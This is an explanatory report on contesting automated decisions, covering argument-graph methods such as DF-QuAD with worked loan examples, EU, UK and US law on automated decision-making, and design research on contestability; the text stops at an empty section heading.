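# Contesting AI decisions through computational argumentation

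## What is a contestable decision, and how does an argument graph produce a verdict?

A contestable decision is one that the person affected can challenge with reasons, and that the decision maker will change if those reasons are sound. People have long challenged human officials through appeals and complaints. But software now helps decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and it is much less obvious how to argue with it. One proposal comes from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a question as a set of arguments for and against an answer, then calculates which side prevails. If a system reaches its decisions this way, a person could challenge one by changing the arguments, and the system could recalculate the verdict.

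*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical lender with three rules. An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get the loan. Everyone else is refused. The lender therefore refuses an applicant who has a job but once took a career break, whatever the reason for the break.

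This applicant is the decision subject, the person the automated decision affects, and she might ask the bank for four things. She might want an explanation of what in her application led to the refusal. She might want recourse, which is advice on what she could change about herself to get a different answer next time, such as working a few more years without a break. She might want to contest the refusal by giving grounds for thinking it wrong and asking the bank to change it. For example, she might have a letter proving that her employer encouraged the break so that she could train. If the bank accepts her point, she will want redress, the correction that follows a successful challenge. Redress could mean granting her the loan. Leofante and colleagues also suggest rewriting the first rule, with exceptions for training and parental leave. A contestation is local if it changes only her own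 case, and global if it changes the shared rule and therefore the decisions on future applicants.

### Why recourse is not enough

Recourse and contestation are easy to confuse because both end with the applicant getting the loan, but they start from opposite assumptions about whether she would have repaid it, which is what the bank is trying to predict. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), someone who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to become a person who would, whereas someone who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid it and that the bank has misjudged her.

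Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and is cooperative, while contestation concerns a past one and is adversarial, since the bank may prefer that nobody finds its mistake. Different facts are also useful for each. In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Getting another year of experience is sensible career advice, but it gives him no reason to overturn the decision. Kenji can't change his race, but the decision's dependence on it gives him grounds for a complaint. A system that reports only the smallest change that would have got him hired might leave this out.

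Freiesleben and colleagues describe three grounds the loan applicant could offer, the first two of which fit her case well. The bank may hold wrong data, such as a gap in her employment record that never happened. Or the data may be right but incomplete, and she has further evidence that ought to outweigh it. Her employer's letter is evidence of this kind, because the bank's rules don't account for why people take breaks. The third ground applies if other models, built the same way and just as accurate, would have approved her, which would make the refusal look rather arbitrary.

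Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review of a decision from evidence that is enough to overturn it, and their own account requires only the first. They also use "contestability" to mean providing information that could support a demand for review. The more common usage is broader: contestability is the property of a decision system that lets people challenge decisions and have those challenges acted on. This depends partly on law, since European data protection rules include a right to contest some automated decisions, and partly on how the system reasons.

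The reasoning matters because a list of influential features gives a challenger little to work with. Suppose the applicant's career break was parental leave. If the bank tells her only that "career break" counted against her, she can complain about the outcome. If it shows her the rule that treats any break as a lack of continuous employment, she can object, as Leofante and colleagues point out, that the rule is biased against people who take parental leave. Argument graphs show the reasoning in a form that someone can edit.

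### Accepting and rejecting arguments

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) reduced argumentation to a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the non-recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and so far neither side has won. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the reply, and nothing attacks it.

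A semantics is a fixed rule for working out which arguments stand. The grounded semantics, the most cautious of Dung's rules, first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. In the quarrel, the first round accepts the terrorism argument. That defeats the reply about mutual non-recognition, so the second round accepts the first speaker's opening argument, and the third round adds nothing. The return of an argument after its attacker is defeated is called reinstatement, and it accounts for much of the appeal of argument graphs for contestation. Formally, if F(S) is the set of all arguments that the set S defends against every attack, the accepted arguments are the smallest set for which F(S) = S. If the quarrel had stopped at the stalemate, the grounded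 semantics would have accepted neither side.

Dung's framework is too simple for the loan decision. If "employment was not continuous" attacks "grant the loan" and nothing attacks that first argument, the framework rejects "grant the loan". It does so even if the applicant's income is ten times the repayments, because it has no support relation and cannot represent one attack as weaker than another.

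### Putting numbers on the graph

The quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, adds both. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, define it as a set of arguments, a set of attacks, a set of supports, and a function that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's worth before its attackers and supporters are considered. A rule called a gradual semantics then uses the base scores, attacks and supports to compute each argument's strength, also between 0 and 1. One argument, the topic argument, represents the decision, and its strength gives the verdict.

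In the graphs that Freedman and colleagues use, every other argument has exactly one path to the topic argument, so the graph is a tree with the decision at its root. An argument is pro if its path contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and con if the number is odd. An argument that attacks an argument against the loan therefore counts in the applicant's favour, which is a softer form of reinstatement.

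Most of the contestable systems that researchers have built this way compute strengths with a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD. It dates from 2016, when Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, proposed it for debates in engineering design and online democracy. It works in two steps. The first combines all the attackers of an argument into a single attacking force, and all its supporters into a single supporting force. In the notation of *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), arguments with strengths x₁ to xₖ have the combined force

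F(x₁, …, xₖ) = 1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₖ)

and the force is 0 if there are no arguments to combine. In words: take how far each argument falls short of 1, multiply the shortfalls together, and subtract the result from 1. Two attackers at 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75. Each further attacker adds something, but less than its own strength, and the total never passes 1.

The second step compares the two forces. Write τ(a) for the base score of an argument a, σ(a) for its strength, v⁻ for the combined force of its attackers and v⁺ for that of its supporters. Then

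σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × (v⁻ − v⁺), if v⁻ is at least as large as v⁺

σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁺ is larger

The difference between the strength of attack and the strength of support determines how far an argument's score moves from its base score. If attack is stronger, the argument loses a fraction of its base score equal to that difference. If support is stronger, it gains the same fraction of the distance between its base score and 1. If they are equal, the score does not change.

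Now the loan. The topic argument is "grant the loan", with a neutral base score of 0.5. Suppose it has one attacker, "employment was not continuous", with a base score of 0.8, and one supporter, "income covers the repayments", with a base score of 0.6. Nothing attacks or supports these two, so their strengths equal their base scores. The attack is stronger by 0.2, and the topic argument ends up at

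0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

The bank grants the loan only if the strength exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so it refuses this application, which has a strength of 0.4. Any challenge the applicant makes must change something in this graph, and the system then recalculates the strength.

Starting from a neutral base score of 0.5 is a policy choice, even if it looks like a default. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that with this base score the two cases merge into one formula, 0.5 + 0.5 × (v⁺ − v⁻). If the threshold is also 0.5, the verdict depends only on whether the combined support is larger than the combined attack, and the applicant loses a tie. If the bank had started "grant the loan" at 0.7, on the view that most applicants deserve credit, the same two arguments would have left it at 0.56, above the threshold, and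 she would have received her loan.

Deeper graphs work the same way, from the outermost arguments inwards. In an example from Rago and colleagues, a design team is choosing how to control the ventilation in a room. Two arguments support leaving it to the building management system: this saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants. User controls are fairly simple, occupants who have difficulty will probably have carers, and the building's target market is young professionals. Every argument and option starts at 0.5. The three attackers combine to 0.875, which lowers the argument about elderly occupants to about 0.06. That argument then adds very little to the energy argument, and the building management option finishes at about 0.77. The rival option, user control, has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength,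 so it stays at 0.5 and loses.

The "DF" in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free". Under the older QuAD rule, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, then jump to a fairly high value when someone added one very weak supporter. DF-QuAD removes this jump. If an argument has a base score of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1, adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises its strength only from 0 to 0.005. The inventors thought either behaviour might suit some applications, but the smooth version seems clearly preferable for contestation because a token objection should not swing a verdict.

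*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) discusses DF-QuAD alongside alternatives such as the quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the strengths on each side and shrinks small differences between them. On the loan graph this gives about 0.48, so the bank still refuses. But the two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same arguments and scores. For example, a topic argument might start at 0.5, with one attacker at 0.8 and two supporters at 0.5 each. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.75, finds the attack stronger and returns 0.475, which means a refusal. Quadratic energy adds the supporters to 1.0, finds the support stronger and returns about 0.52, which means an approval. The mathematics can't settle whether two middling reasons should outweigh one good one.

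Yin and colleagues also work with graphs whose edges have weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each attack or support counts. The calculation multiplies each attacker's or supporter's strength by the weight of its edge before combining them. This distinguishes two objections that a single score would conflate: that an argument is false, and that it is true but hardly relevant. If the graph has no loops, one pass from the outer arguments to the topic argument computes every strength. With loops, the strengths may never converge, in which case the system produces no verdict.

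### Where the arguments and scores come from

The description so far doesn't explain who wrote "employment was not continuous" or why it got 0.8. In the design debates, engineers enter the arguments. Data can also supply the numbers. Yin and colleagues describe a film recommender whose base scores may come from reviews and whose edge weights may reflect a user's tastes. They also note that some neural networks can be read as argument graphs, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks and supports.

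Scores can also come from people's stated preferences. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, convert a person's ranking of arguments into base scores. In their example, a robot feeding someone who cannot eat unaided has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. When all six arguments have a base score of 0.5, the fast pace wins narrowly, 0.505 to 0.5. When the base scores instead follow the user's ranking of safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the same six arguments favour the slow pace, 0.54 to 0.45.

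The newest source is a language model. Freedman and colleagues ask one to write an argument for and an argument against a claim, then ask it to rate how convincing each argument is, and use the ratings as base scores. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument got 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if the strength exceeds 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose without tuning. They also tried two ways of setting the claim's own base score. With a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, the open model Mixtral got 72% of one set of claims right. When the model scored the claim as well, it got 81%. On those claims, at least, the model's score for the claim added information that its two arguments lacked.

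Once the graph, the base scores and the semantics are fixed, the computation always gives the same verdict, and anyone can check it by hand. This is an advantage over asking a language model for a decision directly, but it applies only to the last stage. A language model asked twice may write different arguments or score them differently, and an expert may be wrong. DF-QuAD processes the base scores in the same way whether or not they were chosen carefully.

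It is also unclear what a score of 0.8 means. Much of the work on contestable argument graphs comes from a single group at Imperial College London, so an outside critic is useful here. Prakken, of the universities of Utrecht and Groningen, uses Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric to separate three aspects of an argument's strength. He insists that anyone who proposes a gradual semantics should say which aspect it models. In the loan example, the meaning of the score affects how an applicant can contest it. The 0.8 on "employment was not continuous" could be the bank's confidence that the gap happened, a measure of how well gaps predict missed repayments, or a measure of how persuasive loan officers find the point. She could dispute the first with payslips and the second with statistics, but it is hard to see how she could dispute the third.

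## What does the law let a person do about an automated decision?

Suppose the loan applicant has found the score she objects to and has payslips that prove it wrong. Whether the bank has to act on them depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the software made.

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

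If the company relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation, that law must set out its own safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. If a loan officer reads the file and treats the software's output as one consideration among several, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does its right to contest the decision. This gives companies a reason to involve a person, whether or not that person does anything useful. The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated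 over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

### When a score is already a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the resulting scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

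The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that if only the lender's step counted, the agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it.

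The same reasoning would apply to an argument graph. If an outside firm calculated a strength of 0.4 for "grant the loan", and banks almost always refused anyone below 0.5, the firm would be making the decision for the purposes of Article 22. The answer is less clear if banks depart from the score in, say, a quarter of cases, because the Court gave no percentage.

### What the company has to explain

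A person who wants to challenge a score first has to find out how the company reached it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to ask whether a company makes automated decisions about her. If it does, the company must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Lawyers argued for years about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result.

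The Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. An Austrian phone company had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating, and a court later found that it had explained too little. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna city administration refused because it thought the firm had already done enough.

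The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach its result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. A bank that answered the loan applicant with the DF-QuAD equations would presumably fail this test.

The Court then suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. This is rather odd, because that information suits recourse better than contestation. If CK learns that a higher income would have got her the phone contract, she knows what to change, but not whether the firm had her income right or whether income deserved so much weight. Kenji, the job applicant in Huang and Grote's example, had the same difficulty.

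Other parts of the judgment are more helpful to someone contesting a decision. The Court treated the explanation as a means of exercising the rights in Article 22(3), since people can hardly contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. On that view, even a clear explanation fails if it gives the person nothing to dispute.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal a business secret, but the Court ruled that a member state cannot decide the matter in advance with a general rule. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides whether it is a secret and weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case. The person may still never see the information.

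### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest GDPR penalty to date.

The case began in France in 2020, when more than 170 drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions*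 (2026), the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account could not earn. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that there is no final court ruling yet.

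The fine concerns what should have happened before the drivers lost their accounts. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes a statement by Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. The prohibition in Article 22(1) covers decisions made without that review. The right to contest in Article 22(3) applies after the decision, and the published summaries don't explain what Uber would have had to do for a driver who wrote in to say that a fraud alert was mistaken.

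The fine is also a poor remedy for the drivers. It came six years after the complaint, and they don't receive the money. A driver who wants compensation for lost income has to claim it separately under Article 82 of the GDPR.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Dutch authority applied to Uber, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, prints the current and proposed texts side by side in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026). Article 22 currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions, while the Commission's version begins with the conditions under which companies may make them. The new version would also let a company treat automation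 as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision instead.

That last change would take an argument away from the loan applicant. Under the current text, she can argue that the bank did not need to automate its decision, because loan officers managed without automation for decades. The Commission left the safeguards in Article 22(3) unchanged, so she would keep the right to contest, but she would probably face more automated decisions. EDRi opposes any rewriting of the article and warns that the proposed change would normalise automated decisions in areas such as employment and finance.

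A less conspicuous amendment could make it harder to prepare a challenge. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Our applicant wants her data to overturn a loan refusal. The bank could well argue that this purpose is not data protection, but it would still have to show that her request was abusive.

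The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen on changing Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a first draft of their position had dropped the Commission's version by March 2026. A later draft, the Council's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), reworded the article but restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and repeated the three safeguards.

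None of this is law yet. The Council announced its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Four days later, Parliament still had none (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, unions and academics was still urging legislators to resist the changes (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). For now, the version of Article 22 that the regulators applied to Uber remains in force in the EU.

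### What does it mean to "contest" a decision?

The GDPR does not define "contest", which can be read in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, the applicant has a right to be heard, so she sends in her payslips and someone at the bank reads them. On a broader reading, she gets a new decision made by a human. On the most demanding reading, she also gets a reasoned answer, in which the bank either changes the decision or explains why her objection fails.

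The text favours the demanding reading, at least slightly. Article 22(3) lists the right to contest separately from human intervention and the expression of a point of view, and the legislators would have had no reason to include it if it only repeated one of those. The German version of the regulation uses *Anfechtung*, which German lawyers also use for actions to have a contract or an official act set aside.

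However, Article 22 contains no procedure. It does not specify what standard the bank should apply when it reviews a decision, who should conduct the review, or whether the bank must give reasons for the result. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but the preamble is not binding. Article 12 helps somewhat by giving companies one month, extendable by two more in complex cases, to tell people what action they have taken on a request under Articles 15 to 22. A company that takes no action must explain why. But a bank that reviewed the file and upheld its refusal could argue that the review counted as action and that it owed the applicant no further reasons.

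Bayamlıoğlu's *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022) treats the right to contest as the central provision, a guarantee of due process, and works out from it what companies have to disclose. Much of the earlier scholarship asked instead whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and treated contestation as one possible use of an explanation. On Bayamlıoğlu's approach, the bank must give the applicant whatever she needs to argue that the refusal was unjustified, which would include both the rule about career breaks and the data the bank fed into it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports part of this approach, since it also ties explanation to the ability to contest, but it does not require companies to justify their rules.

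In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) focus more on what a good right to contest would look like. Writing for an American audience when most US proposals relied on checking systems in advance, they argue that individuals should also be able to challenge decisions. They draw on the long American tradition of due process, the principle that people should get a fair procedure before an authority takes something important from them.

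They classify rights to contest by whether the law sets out precise steps or only a general standard, and by whether it offers just a procedure or also gives the challenger substantive rights that determine when she ought to win. The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard and mostly procedural. They contrast it with the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers mistakes on credit card bills. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days, and within two billing cycles it must correct the bill or explain in writing why it thinks the bill is right. It cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

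An American who disputes a restaurant bill on her credit card therefore has a clearer procedure than a European who disputes an automated loan refusal. A general standard has advantages, because the same article has to cover loans, jobs and blocked driver accounts. But in practice it lets the company design the procedure for challenging its own decisions, at least until a regulator or court intervenes.

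Regulators have begun to specify what the law requires in practice. PPC Land reports that draft Dutch guidance, released for consultation in March 2025, would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to do so when warranted. A second consultation, in April 2026, covered the right to an explanation. The Dutch authority also found in a survey that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. Any right that people have to invoke for themselves has this weakness, which is a good reason to follow Kaminski and Urban in treating such a right as adding to general regulation, not replacing it.

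### Newer rules are more specific

Two recent EU directives go further than the GDPR for particular groups of people. The first, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, would help the loan applicant. Under its rules, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The creditor must explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. The consumer can give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. If the creditor refuses an application after an automated assessment, it must also tell her about these rights and how to contest the decision. These rights apply even when a loan officer is involved, so the directive closes much of the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR.

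The 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people such as Uber's drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. This procedure is close to the demanding reading of "contest". It also suggests that EU legislators can require a reasoned answer explicitly when they want one, which somewhat weakens the claim that the single word "contest" in the GDPR already requires it.

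The EU's AI Act is broader but gives people fewer rights. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment, even if the software did not act alone. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives her no right to a review or a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already entitle her to the explanation.

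It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A separate omnibus for the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it was not postponed and has applied since the original date of 2 August 2026. However, the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives December 2027 as the date for the rules on Annex III systems and makes no exception for Article 86.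 A cautious applicant would rely on the GDPR and the credit directive instead.

Britain has moved in the direction the European Commission wanted to go. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so they still do not cover decisions that software merely assists. The Act does not define "contest" either. But since June 2026 it has required organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and tell the complainant the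 outcome, which gives people a partial right to an answer.

In the United States, Colorado has come closest to a general right to contest automated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have given people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the right to correct data and provides for human review and reconsideration where commercially reasonable. Much will depend on that qualification and on the rules the state attorney general is writing to implement the law. A lender that refuses thousands of applications a day might well argue that reviewing each refusal is not commercially reasonable.

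Outside these laws there is only soft law, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Under these principles, people adversely affected by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output. Governments have endorsed the principles, but a person cannot sue a bank for ignoring them.

### What the rules require

Together, the rules contain six requirements, but hardly anyone can rely on all of them. How far editing an argument graph could meet these requirements is a separate question.

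1. **Notice that software made or shaped the decision.** The GDPR requires this for solely automated decisions, as does UK law. The Consumer Credit Directive requires it when a creditor refuses credit after an automated assessment, and Colorado's law will require notice from January 2027.
2. **Reasons.** Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires an explanation on request, with the content set out in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The Consumer Credit Directive requires one for credit assessments, the Platform Work Directive for decisions about platform workers, and Article 86 of the AI Act for high-risk systems once it clearly applies.
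3. **A chance to state one's view.** Article 22(3) of the GDPR, Article 22C of the UK GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive all require this.
4. **A human with authority to change the result.** The GDPR and UK law require human intervention, and the EU regulators' guidelines add the authority. Both EU directives provide for human review, as does Colorado's law, within its commercial limit.
5. **An answer.** The Platform Work Directive requires a substantiated written reply within two weeks. Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to report what they did with a request, usually within a month, and UK law requires them to report the outcome of a complaint.
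6. **A remedy.** The Platform Work Directive requires correction or compensation when a decision infringed a worker's rights. The GDPR lets people correct wrong data, go to court and claim damages, but it contains no express duty to reverse a decision after a successful challenge.

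## What do people need in order to contest a decision?

Even people who are legally entitled to an answer may not be able to find out how to ask for one. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulties, often because the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never got a reply.

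Some design researchers have listed what a contestable system should contain, mostly from theory. Others have asked people what they would do about a decision they thought was wrong, or have followed real disputes.

### What a contestable system should contain

Some of the earliest work concerned professionals. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues were developing software that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy, so the therapist was both its user and its decision subject. According to Lyons and colleagues, the team recommended testing the model for accuracy, making its results legible (with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each result), training the users, and monitoring the system for systematic faults. This advice suits a therapist who uses the software regularly, but a loan applicant may encounter the bank's system only once and won't be trained to use it.

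Almada, writing in 2019 about the GDPR's right to contest, argued that an appeal comes too late to be the only protection. He proposed "contestability by design", which means building a system so that people can intervene at every stage, including while it is being designed. A representative sample of the people it will affect would help design it, which should expose some risks early and leave fewer decisions to dispute.

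Lyons and colleagues studied what organisations expected of contestability, which was one of the AI ethics principles that the Australian government proposed in 2019. Of the published responses to the proposal, 65 discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeals and redress. The respondents raised four questions that someone has to settle before any procedure can work: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review people get. They also described a sequence in which the person learns of the decision, gets an explanation, finds a route to a review, and receives a new outcome. None of them described what that route would look like. Most assumed that existing complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts would be enough, and only a couple considered letting people contest a decision inside the AI system, which is what argument graphs would allow.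 Universities and companies wrote most of the responses, so the responses are better evidence of what institutions will accept than of what decision subjects want.

In 2022 Alfrink and colleagues combined the academic proposals into one framework. It has five features that a system should have:

1. Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second, external system that checks each decision and flags disagreements for a human.
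2. Interactive control over automated decisions, so that people can correct or override a result, or add context that the system lacked.
3. Explanations of the system's behaviour, including the organisation's rules as well as the software's.
4. Human review and intervention requests, which go to someone with the power to change the decision.
5. Tools for scrutiny by decision subjects or third parties, mainly documents about how developers built the system and how well it performs.

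The framework adds six practices for the people who build and run the system:

1. Safeguards before development begins, such as an assessment of likely harms.
2. "Agonistic" development, in which the people affected argue with developers about data and design choices that are still open.
3. Quality assurance during development, including tests for bias.
4. Quality assurance after deployment, which uses appeals as a source of information about faults.
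5. Risk mitigation, chiefly by teaching people what the system can and cannot do.
6. Oversight by third parties, such as public agencies or trusted intermediaries who can inspect material that the organisation keeps secret.

Editing an argument graph is a form of interactive control. In the framework, interactive control is mainly for the staff who operate a system and only in some cases for decision subjects, so letting a loan applicant edit the bank's arguments would go further than most of the design literature. A later design study, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), points out that nobody had validated the framework and that it gives practitioners too little guidance to apply it directly.

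### An explanation is not a justification

All these proposals call for explanations, but the word can mean two different things. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work features in several of the later studies, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result, from a justification, which gives the norm that makes the result acceptable. That norm has to come from outside the system, such as from a law, a company policy or an ethical principle.

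Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, illustrates the difference between an explanation and a justification with a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Suppose the bank limits debt payments to 40% of income, and she pays creditors 1,350 of the 3,000 euros she earns a month, or 45%. The explanation is that the bank calculated that her payments exceed its limit. The justification is that lending to her would break the bank's responsible lending policy, which is supposed to protect borrowers from debts they can't afford.

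She can dispute the figure. If the bank has counted a monthly payment of 300 euros on a car loan that she has already paid off, her true ratio is 35%, and the refusal is wrong by the bank's own rule. Or she can accept the 45% and dispute the threshold. Diakopoulos suggests that she might invoke a norm of fair lending that overrides the bank's policy. If she wants the new loan to pay off more expensive ones, she could also argue that refusing it doesn't serve the policy's purpose of protecting her.

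A letter that gives her the ratio and the limit is enough for her to dispute the figure. To dispute the threshold, she also needs to know why the limit is 40%. "We refused you because our limit is 40%" restates the rule without justifying it. If a model learned the limit from past loans, the bank can report that pattern and still owe her a reason for applying it to her. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires companies to explain the procedure they applied, but it is unclear whether that includes such a reason.

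Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who receive a decision need justifications in particular, and that these shape whether they accept or contest it. A convincing justification can therefore end a dispute. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that explanations should also cover why an organisation built and deployed the system. Neither paper tests its position. However, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation of public-sector AI, and the experts' accounts of explainability divided in much the same way, into descriptive and normative kinds.

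### Does a right to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

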